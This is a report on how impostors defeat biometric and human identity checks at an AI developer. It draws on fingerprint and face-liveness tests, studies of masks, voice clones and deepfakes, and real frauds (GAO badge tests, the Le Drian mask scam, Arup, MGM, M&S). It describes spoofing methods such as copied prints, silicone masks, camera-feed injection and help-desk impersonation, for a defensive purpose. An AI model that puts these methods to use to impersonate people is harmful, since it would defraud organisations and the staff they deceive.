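Laboratory testers always have the right finger, but an impostor has to find out which finger Marsh enrolled and get a usable print of it. Watching her at the door would show which finger she uses. The print might come from a photograph of her hand, or from a glass or phone screen she has touched, though many prints left on objects will be smudged or incomplete. INCIBE's *Fingerprint cloning through digital photographs*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes Japanese research in which prints could be copied from pictures taken up to three metres away. That does not establish how often a door reader would accept such a copy.

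The number of tries matters a great deal. In 2020 Apple's devices asked for a PIN after five failed attempts. Samsung's allowed 50 with pauses, and a phone from the Chinese brand Honor was still accepting attempts after more than 70. Suppose a door has JIIOV's acceptance rate of 16.5% and allows five tries. If every try were independent, the impostor's chance would be

1 − (1 − 0.165)^5 ≈ 0.59

If instead a given copy either always works or never does, the chance stays at 16.5% however many times the impostor tries it. The real chance is presumably somewhere between the two. Rascagneres and Ventura say that limiting attempts is the best defence available to manufacturers, and a door controller can apply a limit just as a phone can. However, genuine staff with dry fingers will sometimes lock themselves out.

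None of these experiments measured the effect of an attendant. The testers worked in private and without time limits. An attendant might notice an odd-looking fingertip or ask why a visitor has failed four times. The attendant might also feel sorry for the visitor and let them in, particularly if the reader rejects a fifth of legitimate users' attempts.

The benefit of a second factor is easier to assess. Marsh's door also requires her badge, so a copied fingerprint alone won't open it. If the company stopped requiring badges, any employee's print would open the door, and the impostor could copy whichever print was clearest. Inside the building, where a fingerprint only unlocks a passkey on a particular laptop, the impostor would need that laptop as well as the copied fingerprint.

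Rascagneres and Ventura think a fingerprint is good enough for most people, but they advise anyone whom a well-funded attacker might target to rely on strong passwords and a physical token. A release engineer at an AI developer fits that description fairly well, so a developer that has fingerprint scanners at its doors, as OpenAI reportedly does, should not treat a match as sufficient proof of identity.

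If Marsh loses her badge, the security desk can cancel it and print another the same day, but it can't replace her fingerprint. She could enrol one of her nine other fingers, though the copy would still work anywhere else that holds the old print. She might also never find out that a copy exists, because nothing would be missing.

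## Laboratory tests of masks and fake faces

An impostor can get an image of Marsh's face more easily than one of her fingerprint, because her face may already appear on a company web page or in a conference video. Whether a camera accepts a copy of her face depends on what the camera measures.

### How a machine compares two faces

Face recognition software finds the face in a picture, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes sit in standard positions. A neural network converts the adjusted image into a list of numbers, usually several hundred. Developers train the network on photographs of many people until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people don't. The list from Marsh's enrolment photograph is called her template.

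A common measure of how similar two lists a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the lengths of the lists keeps the result between −1 and 1. If each list had only two numbers, Marsh's template might be (0.6, 0.8) and this morning's picture might give (0.8, 0.6). Both lists have length 1, so the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger whose picture gives (0.8, −0.6) scores 0, so a threshold of 0.5 would admit Marsh and reject the stranger.

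The better systems are very good at rejecting impostors who don't use a mask or fake face. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 16 systems with 1,633 paid volunteers. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that 63% of the systems rejected random strangers more than 99.99% of the time. Strangers who matched the target's demographics succeeded ten times as often, so sending a woman of about Marsh's age might improve an attacker's odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is still poor for someone standing at a door.

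A good photograph of Marsh would do far better, because the network gives it nearly the same numbers as Marsh's real face. The system therefore also needs a liveness check.

### What depth, infrared and motion add

A depth sensor measures how far away each part of the face is, for instance by timing reflected light. It can detect a photograph or a tablet screen because these are flat, however good the likeness. A mask has a nose and cheekbones, so depth alone is little help in detecting one.

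Near-infrared cameras light the face with wavelengths people can't see. Most screens show almost nothing at those wavelengths, and skin reflects them differently from paper and many mask materials. This gives the cameras some chance of detecting masks, though a smaller one if the material reflects like skin.

An active motion check requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while a passive check uses whatever the camera captures without requesting a movement. A still photograph can't make the requested movement, and a recording will probably fail if the request is unpredictable. But a person wearing a mask can turn their head when asked.

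### NIST's test of 82 detectors

In early 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited developers anywhere to submit software that detects fake faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports tests of 82 algorithms from 45 developers on stored pictures, roughly 20,000 showing attacks and 21,000 showing genuine faces. NIST does not appear to have published a later edition.

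Five of the nine types of attack could be used to impersonate someone, while the other four could only hide a person's identity, as a surgical mask does. For the results below, Ngan and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of genuine faces, then counted the fakes it missed.

| Impersonation attack | Pictures | Missed by the best detector | Missed by the tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
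| Photo or screen, edges out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask of the whole head | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% | 59% |

The top ten are not typical. The middle-ranked detector missed about 82% of silicone masks, and sixteen detectors missed all of them. Some of those sixteen were better than this result suggests. Five had refused to process more than 1% of the genuine pictures, and NIST counts a refusal as a false alarm, so no setting could have brought them within the 1% limit on false alarms. Another, from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics, could catch 99% of the masks at a slightly looser setting that flagged 1.4% of genuine faces.

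Despite the perfect score on 207 mask pictures, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.4%, calculated with the same shortcut as for the fingerprint tests. It could be higher if several pictures show the same mask.

Detectors seem to have relied partly on the edge of the paper or the hands holding the tablet. When Ngan and colleagues zoomed in to remove both, error rates rose for every algorithm. An impostor at a door could get the same effect by holding the picture closer to the camera, although a depth sensor would still detect that it was flat.

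NIST named only the attack types that several developers could detect well, so the results for those types make the technology look better than it is. All nine types were already public knowledge, so developers could have prepared for them, but the middle-ranked detector missed around 90% of the attacks in each impersonation type that NIST didn't name. For type 4, even the best detector had to flag 20% of genuine faces to catch 99% of the fakes. At Marsh's company, that would mean stopping about 100 of the 500 staff every morning.

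Adding together the scores of four of the more accurate detectors worked better than the best single detector on every impersonation type. Using video instead of still images helped less reliably. On a small set of 79 attack videos, one detector's miss rate fell from 10% on matching stills to 4% on video, while another's rose from 1% to 4%.

The test used only ordinary colour pictures, without depth, infrared or active checks. It also measured only detection, not how often a mask would match the template of the person it imitates.

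### The Homeland Security tests on phones

DHS has tested commercial smartphone liveness checks, which can also reject genuine users. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* describes the 2024 round, in which DHS assessed six active and 15 passive systems using selfies from 661 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every fake. One system let through 88% of screens and printouts, compared with a median of 2%.

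More sophisticated fakes did better in tests by DHS, which sorted its attacks into classes A, B and C, from least to most sophisticated, and tested each active system on two kinds of phone. Ten of the 12 combinations of system and phone met the limit for class A, but only six met it for classes B and C.

The active systems rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, and none met the benchmark of under 3%. The error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The French company Idemia correctly announced that its active system had caught every fake, but that system also missed the benchmark for genuine users.

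DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems in a new round in 2025. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only three active systems and one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping fakes. The passive one, from the American company Paravision, accepted 1.7% of fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, in about 2.3 seconds. Idemia's active system accepted 3.3% of fakes, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds.

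One system accepted no fakes in 2025, compared with four in 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, the 2025 system came from Identy.io and narrowly failed to meet the 5% limit for rejected genuine users. Detection may not have got worse, since the systems differed between the two years and the attacks may have too.

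The company Aware entered one active and one passive system. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the active system stopped every class A and B attack and the passive system stopped every class C attack. The two may well miss different fakes, in which case running both would be safer than running either alone. That would fit NIST's result from combining detectors, but requiring both systems to accept a user would reject more genuine users.

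### Injecting a face behind the camera

In an injection attack, the software receives a file or a stream from another program, disguised as a camera feed. Ngan and colleagues point out that on personal devices, a virtual camera is hard to tell from a physical one.

An injected video contains no tablet edge, paper texture or odd reflection for a mask check to find. If it is real footage of Marsh, an image check would correctly find a living woman. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, makes the same point about footage of identity theft victims. Active checks help somewhat because old footage can't respond to a new request, but they help less against software that alters an impostor's face as the impostor moves.

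Better liveness checks may have made injection more common. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the test laboratory CLR Labs says that the best detectors easily spot a face on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat, because an attacker who has found a way to inject video into a product can reuse it without having to appear in a mask each time.

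Testers had no common method for measuring resistance to injection attacks until October 2024, when the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). The specification defines the attacks and gives guidance on detecting them and planning tests. Testers also have to check that the system accepts genuine users. The specification is provisional for three years, and after two years CEN's members comment on whether it should become a full European standard.

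An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, will cover much of the same material but is still a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the standard's planned publication year and reports that iBeta, a commercial test laboratory, has begun testing products against the European document.

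Temoshok and colleagues recommend confirming that data came from a genuine sensor, and verified camera hardware is one way to do this. The camera signs what it records with a secret key, so the software can reject a virtual camera without analysing the picture. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider this technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, and many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

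A verified camera pointed at a mask would produce a valid signature, so the system still needs a liveness check. The Swedish edition of the European specification, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), explicitly excludes cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the tamper-resistant chips that would hold the key. A company that relied on signed video would need separate evidence that nobody can extract the key.

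Published detection rates for injection attacks are scarce. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* claims that the British company's product blocked every attempt during 40 days of independent testing and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. It's encouraging that the claim covers both missed attacks and rejected genuine users. But it doesn't give the number of attempts, so it doesn't allow a calculation like the one for NIST's 207 mask pictures. The DHS and NIST tests didn't include injection attacks.

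### A door, a laptop and a remote check

Marsh's employer might check her face in three situations. A door camera could replace her fingerprint reader, her laptop could unlock when she looks at it, and the company could ask her to film herself for a remote identity check before it replaces a lost key.

| | Door camera | Laptop | Remote identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker has to be | At the door | At the laptop | Almost anywhere |
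| Photos, screens and masks | Possible, perhaps in view of a guard | Possible in private | Possible in private |
| Injection | Needs access to the camera's cable or network | Needs a way to pass off false data as the camera's | Often possible from the attacker's own device |
| Closest test | NIST's pictures from fixed cameras | None of those above | DHS tests on phones; injection tests under CEN/TS 18099 |

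An attacker would most naturally use a mask at the door. NIST's pictures are fairly similar to what a door camera records, since they show one cooperative person, roughly centred, in front of a fixed camera. Installers can also control the lighting and add depth and infrared sensors, so a well-equipped door should do better than NIST's figures for colour pictures, though how much better is unknown. Injection is harder because the attacker first has to reach the wiring or network behind the camera, but a company that spends its whole budget on mask detection could leave that connection unprotected.

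The evidence is weakest for laptops. Many laptops that unlock by face use infrared, which NIST didn't test, and DHS tested phones. An attacker with a stolen laptop can work unhurried and unguarded, although the operating system may require a PIN after several failures. They might also attack the connection between the camera and the computer. Blackwing's success against laptop fingerprint readers makes that worth testing, but it doesn't show that cameras have the same flaw.

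In a remote check, the attacker often controls the phone or computer that supplies the video. This makes injection the greater worry, so a buyer needs more than a good result in the DHS tests. If the check is a live call with a member of staff, the outcome also depends partly on whether that person notices anything wrong.

### Carrying the results over to a workplace

A well-funded impostor would probably use a mask made to look like Marsh rather than one off the shelf. NIST and DHS tested liveness and matching separately, so their results can't show how often such a mask would pass both checks. Multiplying the two rates wouldn't give a reliable estimate either, because whatever makes a mask more lifelike may help it pass both.

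Detectors can also struggle with unfamiliar attacks. In the fingerprint competitions, they did worse on readers and fakes that were not in their training data, and NIST's tests with undisclosed attacks give some reason to expect the same with faces. Researchers are trying to train detectors on a wider range of attacks. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes a collection of 679,097 fake videos of 2,875 people, covering 14 types of physical attack and 40 types of digital attack. By comparison, NIST had 207 pictures and 10 videos of silicone masks. The 137 teams in the challenge had to detect both physical and digital attacks with one system. Even a detector trained on all 54 types may fail on a new one.

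Better sensors would help more against some attacks than others. DHS found that results varied considerably between phones, which suggests that the camera matters as well as the software. A door with a depth sensor should reject photographs and screens more reliably than a phone without one. The argument that better sensors would stop masks depends mostly on infrared, but neither NIST nor DHS published a figure for a high-security infrared door camera tested against a silicone mask.

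A workplace can also use stricter settings. DHS asked for few rejections because it had public services and banks in mind, and a bank that turns away 5% of its customers loses business. An AI developer can send a rejected employee to the security desk, which takes a few minutes. If Marsh's company rejected 5% of its staff, it would send about 25 people a day to the desk. That's tolerable as long as the guard keeps checking each of them properly.

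NIST didn't charge developers to take part and published the results for every algorithm under its developer's name, including the failures. DHS published results under labels such as PAD-A2, so the public learns which company made a system only if the company reveals it. Mainly companies with good results have a reason to do so. Vendors' announcements are also biased toward good results, even when an outside laboratory did the testing. An AI developer choosing a face reader could ask each vendor for its DHS label, along with the rates of accepted fakes and rejected staff at the setting the vendor proposes to install.

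## Experiments on whether people notice an impostor

If a face reader rejects Helen Marsh, a guard at the security desk has to decide whether she is the woman on her badge. Psychologists have measured how well people make such decisions, usually by showing volunteers masks, photographs or recordings. Only a few of their experiments tested guards or passport officers, and none of the experiments described below tested help desk workers on calls from an impostor.

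### Realistic masks

Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2017), in *Hyper-realistic face masks*, tested silicone masks that cover the whole head and neck and move with the wearer's face. They gave 60 volunteers in York 20 photographs each, one of which showed a man in a mask, and asked them to rate each person's age, trustworthiness, dominance and attractiveness. Nobody mentioned a mask afterwards, even when the questionnaire asked whether any face had seemed unusual. When the volunteers learned there was a mask and looked again, 70% found it, but they also picked out an average of 2.5 real faces. In Kyoto, where 60 more volunteers saw the same Western faces, fewer than half found the mask.

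The team then sat a man on a bench in a university courtyard and asked passers-by about him. Of the 160 people who saw him in a realistic mask, two mentioned it without prompting. The number rose to five when the experimenters asked about anything unusual, and all five had stood about 5 metres away rather than 20.

These counts probably understate how many people noticed. Other passers-by saw a man in a green Halloween mask or a black butterfly-shaped one, and more than half didn't mention the mask when first asked what they thought of him. The last question, whether he was wearing a mask, is a fairer test of what people saw. About 97% said yes for the party masks, 43% for the realistic masks and 9% for a bare face. So some people did notice the realistic masks, though most took them for real faces. For an employer, it makes little difference whether a receptionist misses a mask or is too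 polite to mention it.

In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020), 54 visitors to London's Science Museum played passport officer while a masked man sat 2 metres away, farther than a guard would normally stand. Seven visitors (13%) gave the mask as a reason to refuse him entry. Five more said he had disguised himself when they saw that option on a list. After reading that he sometimes wore a mask to commit fraud, 90% said he was wearing one. He never took the mask off, so the experiment can't show how many visitors would have said the same about his real face.

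About half the visitors got a passport with a photograph of a different man who resembled the mask, and 8% of them, only about two people, accepted it. Robertson and colleagues chose the photograph to suit a mask they already had, and they point out that a mask made to match a particular photograph could fool more people.

People spot masks somewhat better when they have more time. In *More human than human* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2019), people who were asked which of two photographs showed a mask were wrong 33% of the time after a half-second look and 20% of the time with no time limit. Some people are also much better at this than others. In *Individual differences in hyper-realistic mask detection*, Sanders and Jenkins (2018) told 30 volunteers that half the pictures would show masks, and individual volunteers caught between 5% and 100% of the realistic masks. An employer could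 therefore test guards for this skill, but would need a separate test for matching faces to photographs, because the museum visitors who were good at matching were no better at spotting the mask.

### Matching a stranger to a photograph

An impostor with a stolen badge may not need a mask if the guard is bad at comparing faces. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. Students walked up to their desks, and the officers had ten seconds to compare each student with a photograph on a laptop. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of those that showed the student.

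The test was easy in some ways. The valid photographs were only a few days old, and the experimenters had to pick each false one from a small and varied group of students. A real impostor could look for a closer match or change their hair. The officers also knew they were being tested.

Experience didn't help, although some officers had done the job for over twenty years. In a second test, with pairs of photographs, officers were not significantly more accurate overall than students. White and colleagues suggest that officers learn little from the job because they rarely find out whether they were right. A few officers made no errors, while others scored below 70%. An employer would therefore probably gain more by choosing guards for this ability than by sending them on the kind of course most of these officers had taken.

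### When impostors are rare

About half of the photographs in the Sydney test were false, whereas a guard at the entrance to Marsh's office might work for years without meeting an impostor. That rarity seems to make impostors harder to catch. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were.

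When nearly every pair of faces matches, people may miss the rare mismatch because they stop looking too soon or because they demand stronger evidence before calling a pair a mismatch. *You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) supports the second explanation. In the first experiment, 91 students rated on a six-point scale how sure they were that two faces matched. When mismatches were rare, the students became more willing to say "same", while their ability to tell faces apart changed much less. In later experiments, using older photographs and giving some students feedback on their answers both made the problem worse. Feedback may remind people how rare mismatches are.

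Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) report in *When experience does not promote expertise* that security professionals also miss rare false IDs. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* mentions two studies in which the frequency of mismatches made no significant difference.

Some arithmetic shows why a guard might become lenient. Suppose the guard checks 500 employees a day for 250 days with the error rates from Sydney, and one impostor turns up during the year:

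false alarms = 500 × 250 × 0.06 = 7,500

expected catches = 1 × 0.86 = 0.86

A guard who challenged 30 innocent people every morning would soon learn to wave people through. In practice the guard would get to know the regular staff and raise fewer false alarms, but this familiarity doesn't help with visitors, contractors or new starters.

Giving a guard face recognition software helps less than one might hope. Mueller and colleagues showed people 160 pairs of faces along with a program's verdict on each. They told participants that the program had been over 99.9% accurate on similar faces, and it was right on every pair in the test. No participant got every pair right, so each must have overruled a correct verdict at least once. If Marsh's employer lets guards overrule the face reader, they may admit strangers whom it correctly rejected. The test didn't include masks, however, and a guard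 might notice a mask that the program missed.

### Cloned voices

An impostor on the phone can use a voice clone, a synthetic voice built from recordings of a real person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service, played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both.

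| Pair of clips | Share of pairs a typical (median) listener judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. They knew that some voices were fake, whereas a help desk worker who takes a call from "Marsh" has no particular reason to suspect a fake.

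The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and the listeners couldn't ask the speaker anything. Longer clips made people better at telling real voices from clones. But in the first experiment, longer clips also made them more likely to say that a voice and its clone were the same person, so keeping a suspicious caller talking may not help. A caller also has to give a believable reason for the request, so the experiment doesn't show that a cloned voice would succeed in 83% of calls.

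People who are on the alert for fakes can mistake real voices for fake ones. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) tested 1,768 people and found a typical accuracy of about 67%, rising to 72% among those who rated themselves IT experts. Participants did worse on real recordings than on most kinds of fake, because they had become suspicious of everything they heard. By contrast, listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tended to judge clones to be human. A help desk that trained its staff to distrust odd-sounding voices would probably refuse a real employee who had a cold.

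### Synthetic video

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers on deepfakes, which are AI-generated media made to look or sound real. People's pooled accuracy was 55% overall, 57% for video and 62% for audio, according to the vendor summary in Ceartas' *Deepfake Detection Benchmark (Quarterly)*. Guessing would usually give 50%, and the preprint was titled *As good as chance*.

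An average over so many papers mixes crude fakes with good ones. In *DF26* (2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged whether videos from a new collection and two earlier ones were fake. Although they were looking for fakes and could watch each clip up to ten times, they caught only 52.6% of the fakes in the new collection, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in the earlier two. They still did better than guessing, because they called only 24% of the genuine videos in the new collection fake.

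Viewers also can't tell when they are likely to be wrong. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly identified 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos, but were equally confident about both. So staff told to "report the call if you feel unsure" would miss many fakes.

All of these studies used recordings. In a live meeting, a colleague might expose the fake Marsh by asking an unexpected question that the impostor can't answer. But poor video quality could hide flaws that viewers would see in a good recording, and most people are reluctant to publicly accuse a colleague of being fake.

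### Persuasion by AI

An impostor has to look or sound like someone and also make a convincing request. In June 2026, a team from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and Stanford published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026), which describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, who included professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

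The study did not test whether people can spot someone lying about who they are, and changing a person's mind on an issue is different from getting them to reset a password. It is also unclear how well the result, which comes from text conversations, applies to phone calls. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to supplying a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match the AI when it had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. Speech imposes a similar limit, so an AI caller might have less of an advantage over a skilled human fraudster than an AI in a support chat would.

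### What training changes

Organizations usually respond to impersonation by training staff. The best evidence on phishing training comes from a trial at UC San Diego Health, which Ho, Mirian and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees, whom they had randomly divided into five groups, according to slides from the Black Hat talk *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*. One group received no training. The other four received either general advice or advice about the specific phishing email, in static or interactive form.

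The training made very little difference. heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*, named for the size of the benefit, reports that the regular annual security course didn't help either.

Even a small improvement would be worth having if an attacker had to fool one particular person, but often any of several people will do. Suppose an attacker emails 20 engineers, each with an independent 10% chance of falling for it. The chance that at least one does is

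1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If training lowers each engineer's chance by 1.7 percentage points, to 8.3%, the attacker's chance falls to about 82%.

The trial is a limited guide for AI developers. It tested emails rather than calls or visits, and hospital staff may be busier than engineers or less used to thinking about security. It took place in 2023, according to TechSpot, before the latest AI tools for writing such emails were available. It also tested training "as commonly deployed", a phrase quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*, so better courses may exist.

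Training people to recognise fakes has had modest results too. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged videos, learned the correct answers and judged them again. Their accuracy on one set of videos rose from 63.3% to 68.0%, but their confidence remained about 12 points too high. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, short training on fake speech changed listeners' brain responses but not their answers. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled experiments designed to improve detection of fake faces and found an average accuracy of 62.2%, which they considered high compared with other experiments. Training people to follow a fixed procedure could still work, because it doesn't require them to spot a fake.

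### Colleagues who know each other

Nearly all these experiments used strangers, while Marsh's colleagues see her every day, which is a good reason to doubt that the results apply to them. Mueller and colleagues note that matching photographs is easy when people know the face. The University of York's *Study reveals disguises are surprisingly effective* describes research in which disguises reduced people's ability to match faces by around 30%, even after a warning. Only people who knew the faces could reliably see through the disguises.

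There is some evidence that familiarity with the person being imitated also helps people detect fakes. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, lists familiarity among the factors that affect detection. Barrington and colleagues mention a large study in which people told fabricated political speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time, and suggest that politicians are a special case because most listeners know them well.

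The engineer at the next desk would therefore almost certainly notice a stranger in Marsh's chair, and would probably notice one in a wig. None of these experiments tested a silicone mask of Marsh, which is a harder case. Robertson and colleagues think that a moderate resemblance might fool someone who knows the person moderately well, but that it would take a strong resemblance to fool a close colleague.

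But an impostor can choose whom to approach. If 60 of Marsh's 499 colleagues know her well, the other 439 would judge an impostor much as the museum visitors judged the masked man. New employees know hardly anyone, and the help desk may be in another city. The problem is worse at a larger company, since people don't get to know more colleagues just because their employer hires more.

A phone call also hides most of what makes a colleague recognisable. Someone who knows Marsh can't see her height, her walk or who she arrived with, so they have to rely on her voice, which the clone copies. They could ask about something only she should know, but an impostor who has read her messages or overheard her at lunch may have the answer.

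Time pressure is a particular problem for people who have to check strangers. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people were less accurate when they had to hurry and became worse at catching mismatches over a long session. *Face matching in a long task* reports that rest breaks and changes of desk couldn't keep accuracy up. An impostor can choose to arrive at nine in the morning, when the guard has a queue.

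### Checks that don't depend on recognition

Recognition is more useful for stopping people than for letting them in. A guard who thinks a face looks wrong has good reason to investigate, but seeing nothing wrong is only weak evidence of who someone is. An AI developer shouldn't let anyone replace Marsh's hardware key, register a new laptop in her name or grant her access to the release settings because a caller looks or sounds like her. It also shouldn't admit a visitor without a badge on that basis, unless the person at the desk knows Marsh well.

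For requests by phone or video, the simplest alternative is a call-back. The help desk worker ends the call, looks up Marsh's number in a record that existed before the call, and rings her to ask whether she made the request. A convincing voice then hardly helps an impostor, who would need to control Marsh's phone or number, or to have changed the record in advance. Calling back a number that the caller supplies achieves nothing.

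Lost phones remain a problem, because people often contact the help desk after losing one, and an impostor can claim the same. The worker could call Marsh's manager on a known number and ask the manager, who knows her face, to confirm the request with her in person. This would delay the real Marsh by a few hours, and the company has to accept that delay in advance, or staff will make exceptions for anyone who sounds desperate enough.

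None of the experiments measured how often staff skip a call-back when the caller is senior or angry. If workers skip it on one call in ten, and an impostor rings five times and reaches a different worker each time, the chance of avoiding it at least once is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A company can measure its own rate by having testers ring the help desk. It could also set up the reset software to dial the number on record automatically and block the reset until the account's owner confirms the request.

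## Recorded impersonation attacks on companies and governments

The record of real attacks includes only those that somebody noticed and made public, whereas experimenters can count every volunteer who fails to notice a mask. But real attacks involve working guards and help desk staff who aren't expecting a test.

### Entering in person

In April and May 2000, undercover agents from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of the US Congress, tried to enter 19 federal sites and two airports using fake police badges. The sites included the Pentagon and the headquarters of the CIA and FBI. GAO's *Breaches at Federal Agencies and Airports* (2000) reports that the agents got into all 21 places, 18 on the first attempt and three on a second visit.

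The agents used invented names and home-made identity cards that didn't resemble any genuine ones. They told the guards that they were armed law enforcement officers, and the guards let them past the metal detectors without searching them or their bags. In some cases only one agent had to show a badge.

At one of the airports, a contract guard looked at the agents' identification and called a police officer, who arrived after about ten minutes. The officer examined it too, then escorted the agents around the metal detector. The second inspection added little because both people checked the same false cards. A call to the police force named on the cards would have been an independent check.

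The Pentagon was vulnerable partly because of its own rules. A spokesman told CBS News that it had long admitted federal law enforcement officers without question if they showed their badges, a policy then under review. He also said that the agents, who had entered and left the defence secretary's outer office, could never have got any further.

Sixteen of the sites contained the office of a cabinet secretary or agency head. The agents reached the entrance to the office suite at 15 of these and went inside at all five where they tried. Only three sites required an escort, and at one of them the agents separated from their escort and walked around for about 15 minutes.

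No guard uncovered the operation, which became public because GAO told Congress about it. GAO's *Responses of Federal Agencies and Airports We Surveyed About Access Security Improvements* (2001) reports what 43 agencies and airports said about later changes. It is based on a survey, not new entry attempts, so it can't show how many would have stopped the agents the next time.

In October 2010, a man in his early twenties boarded an Air Canada flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver wearing a silicone mask of an elderly white man. According to a Canadian border agency alert that CNN obtained, he had apparently swapped boarding passes with an American passenger born in 1955 and used a frequent-flyer card as identification. Such a card has no photograph, so staff could use it to check only the name.

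The crew noticed that the seemingly old man had young-looking hands. He later went into the toilet and came out without the mask. Border officers met him in Vancouver, where he asked for refugee protection. He had reached Canada, presumably his goal. If he had kept the mask on for the whole flight, the airline might never have learned about the disguise.

### A minister and a finance chief on video

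From 2015, fraudsters called wealthy people and political leaders in the name of Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister. They asked for money to free French hostages and insisted on secrecy, which sounded plausible because France officially doesn't pay ransoms. Some targets also received a Skype call from a man in a silicone mask of Le Drian, sitting in a mock ministerial office.

The victims, who included the Aga Khan, lost about €55 million. They could check the caller's identity only by judging the voice and face themselves, over a poor connection. According to press reports of the trial, there were more than 150 targets, only a few of whom paid. Many of the others became suspicious. Le Drian lodged a complaint, and a Paris court convicted the organisers in 2020.

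The engineering company Arup lost HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to a video fraud in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video meeting with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had faked all of them using public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

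According to police, the fake colleagues hardly interacted with the employee. They gave instructions and ended the meeting, so the fraudsters didn't need a fake that could hold a conversation. The meeting still made the original message more believable, so the employee, despite their suspicion, didn't check it separately until the money was gone.

In both frauds the impostor wanted money and the victim could send it. An attacker who wanted to change an AI model could use the same kind of meeting to get a colleague to approve a release, but the approval would help only if the attacker could also submit the change.

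### Calls to and from the help desk

In September 2023 hackers disrupted MGM Resorts, which runs casinos and hotels in Las Vegas. Slot machines stopped working and guests had trouble with their room keys. According to widely reported claims from the hackers' side, the attack began when a caller posed as an MGM employee whose details were on LinkedIn and persuaded the help desk to give the caller access to that employee's account. MGM noticed the intrusion and shut down systems to contain it. MGM told investors in a filing that the attack had cost about $100 million and that the hackers had taken customers' personal data, but it didn't describe the call.

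The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) suffered a similar attack in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the hackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. He said they had appeared as a particular person, whom he didn't name, and had that person's details, rather than simply asking for a new password. M&S discovered the attack within days, after the hackers had taken customer data. It stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million in profit.

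Neither company has published a recording or transcript of the deception, so it is unclear exactly what the impostor had to know. Norman's account suggests that personal details helped persuade someone at M&S or its contractor. Such details are poor evidence of identity if an attacker can buy them or look them up.

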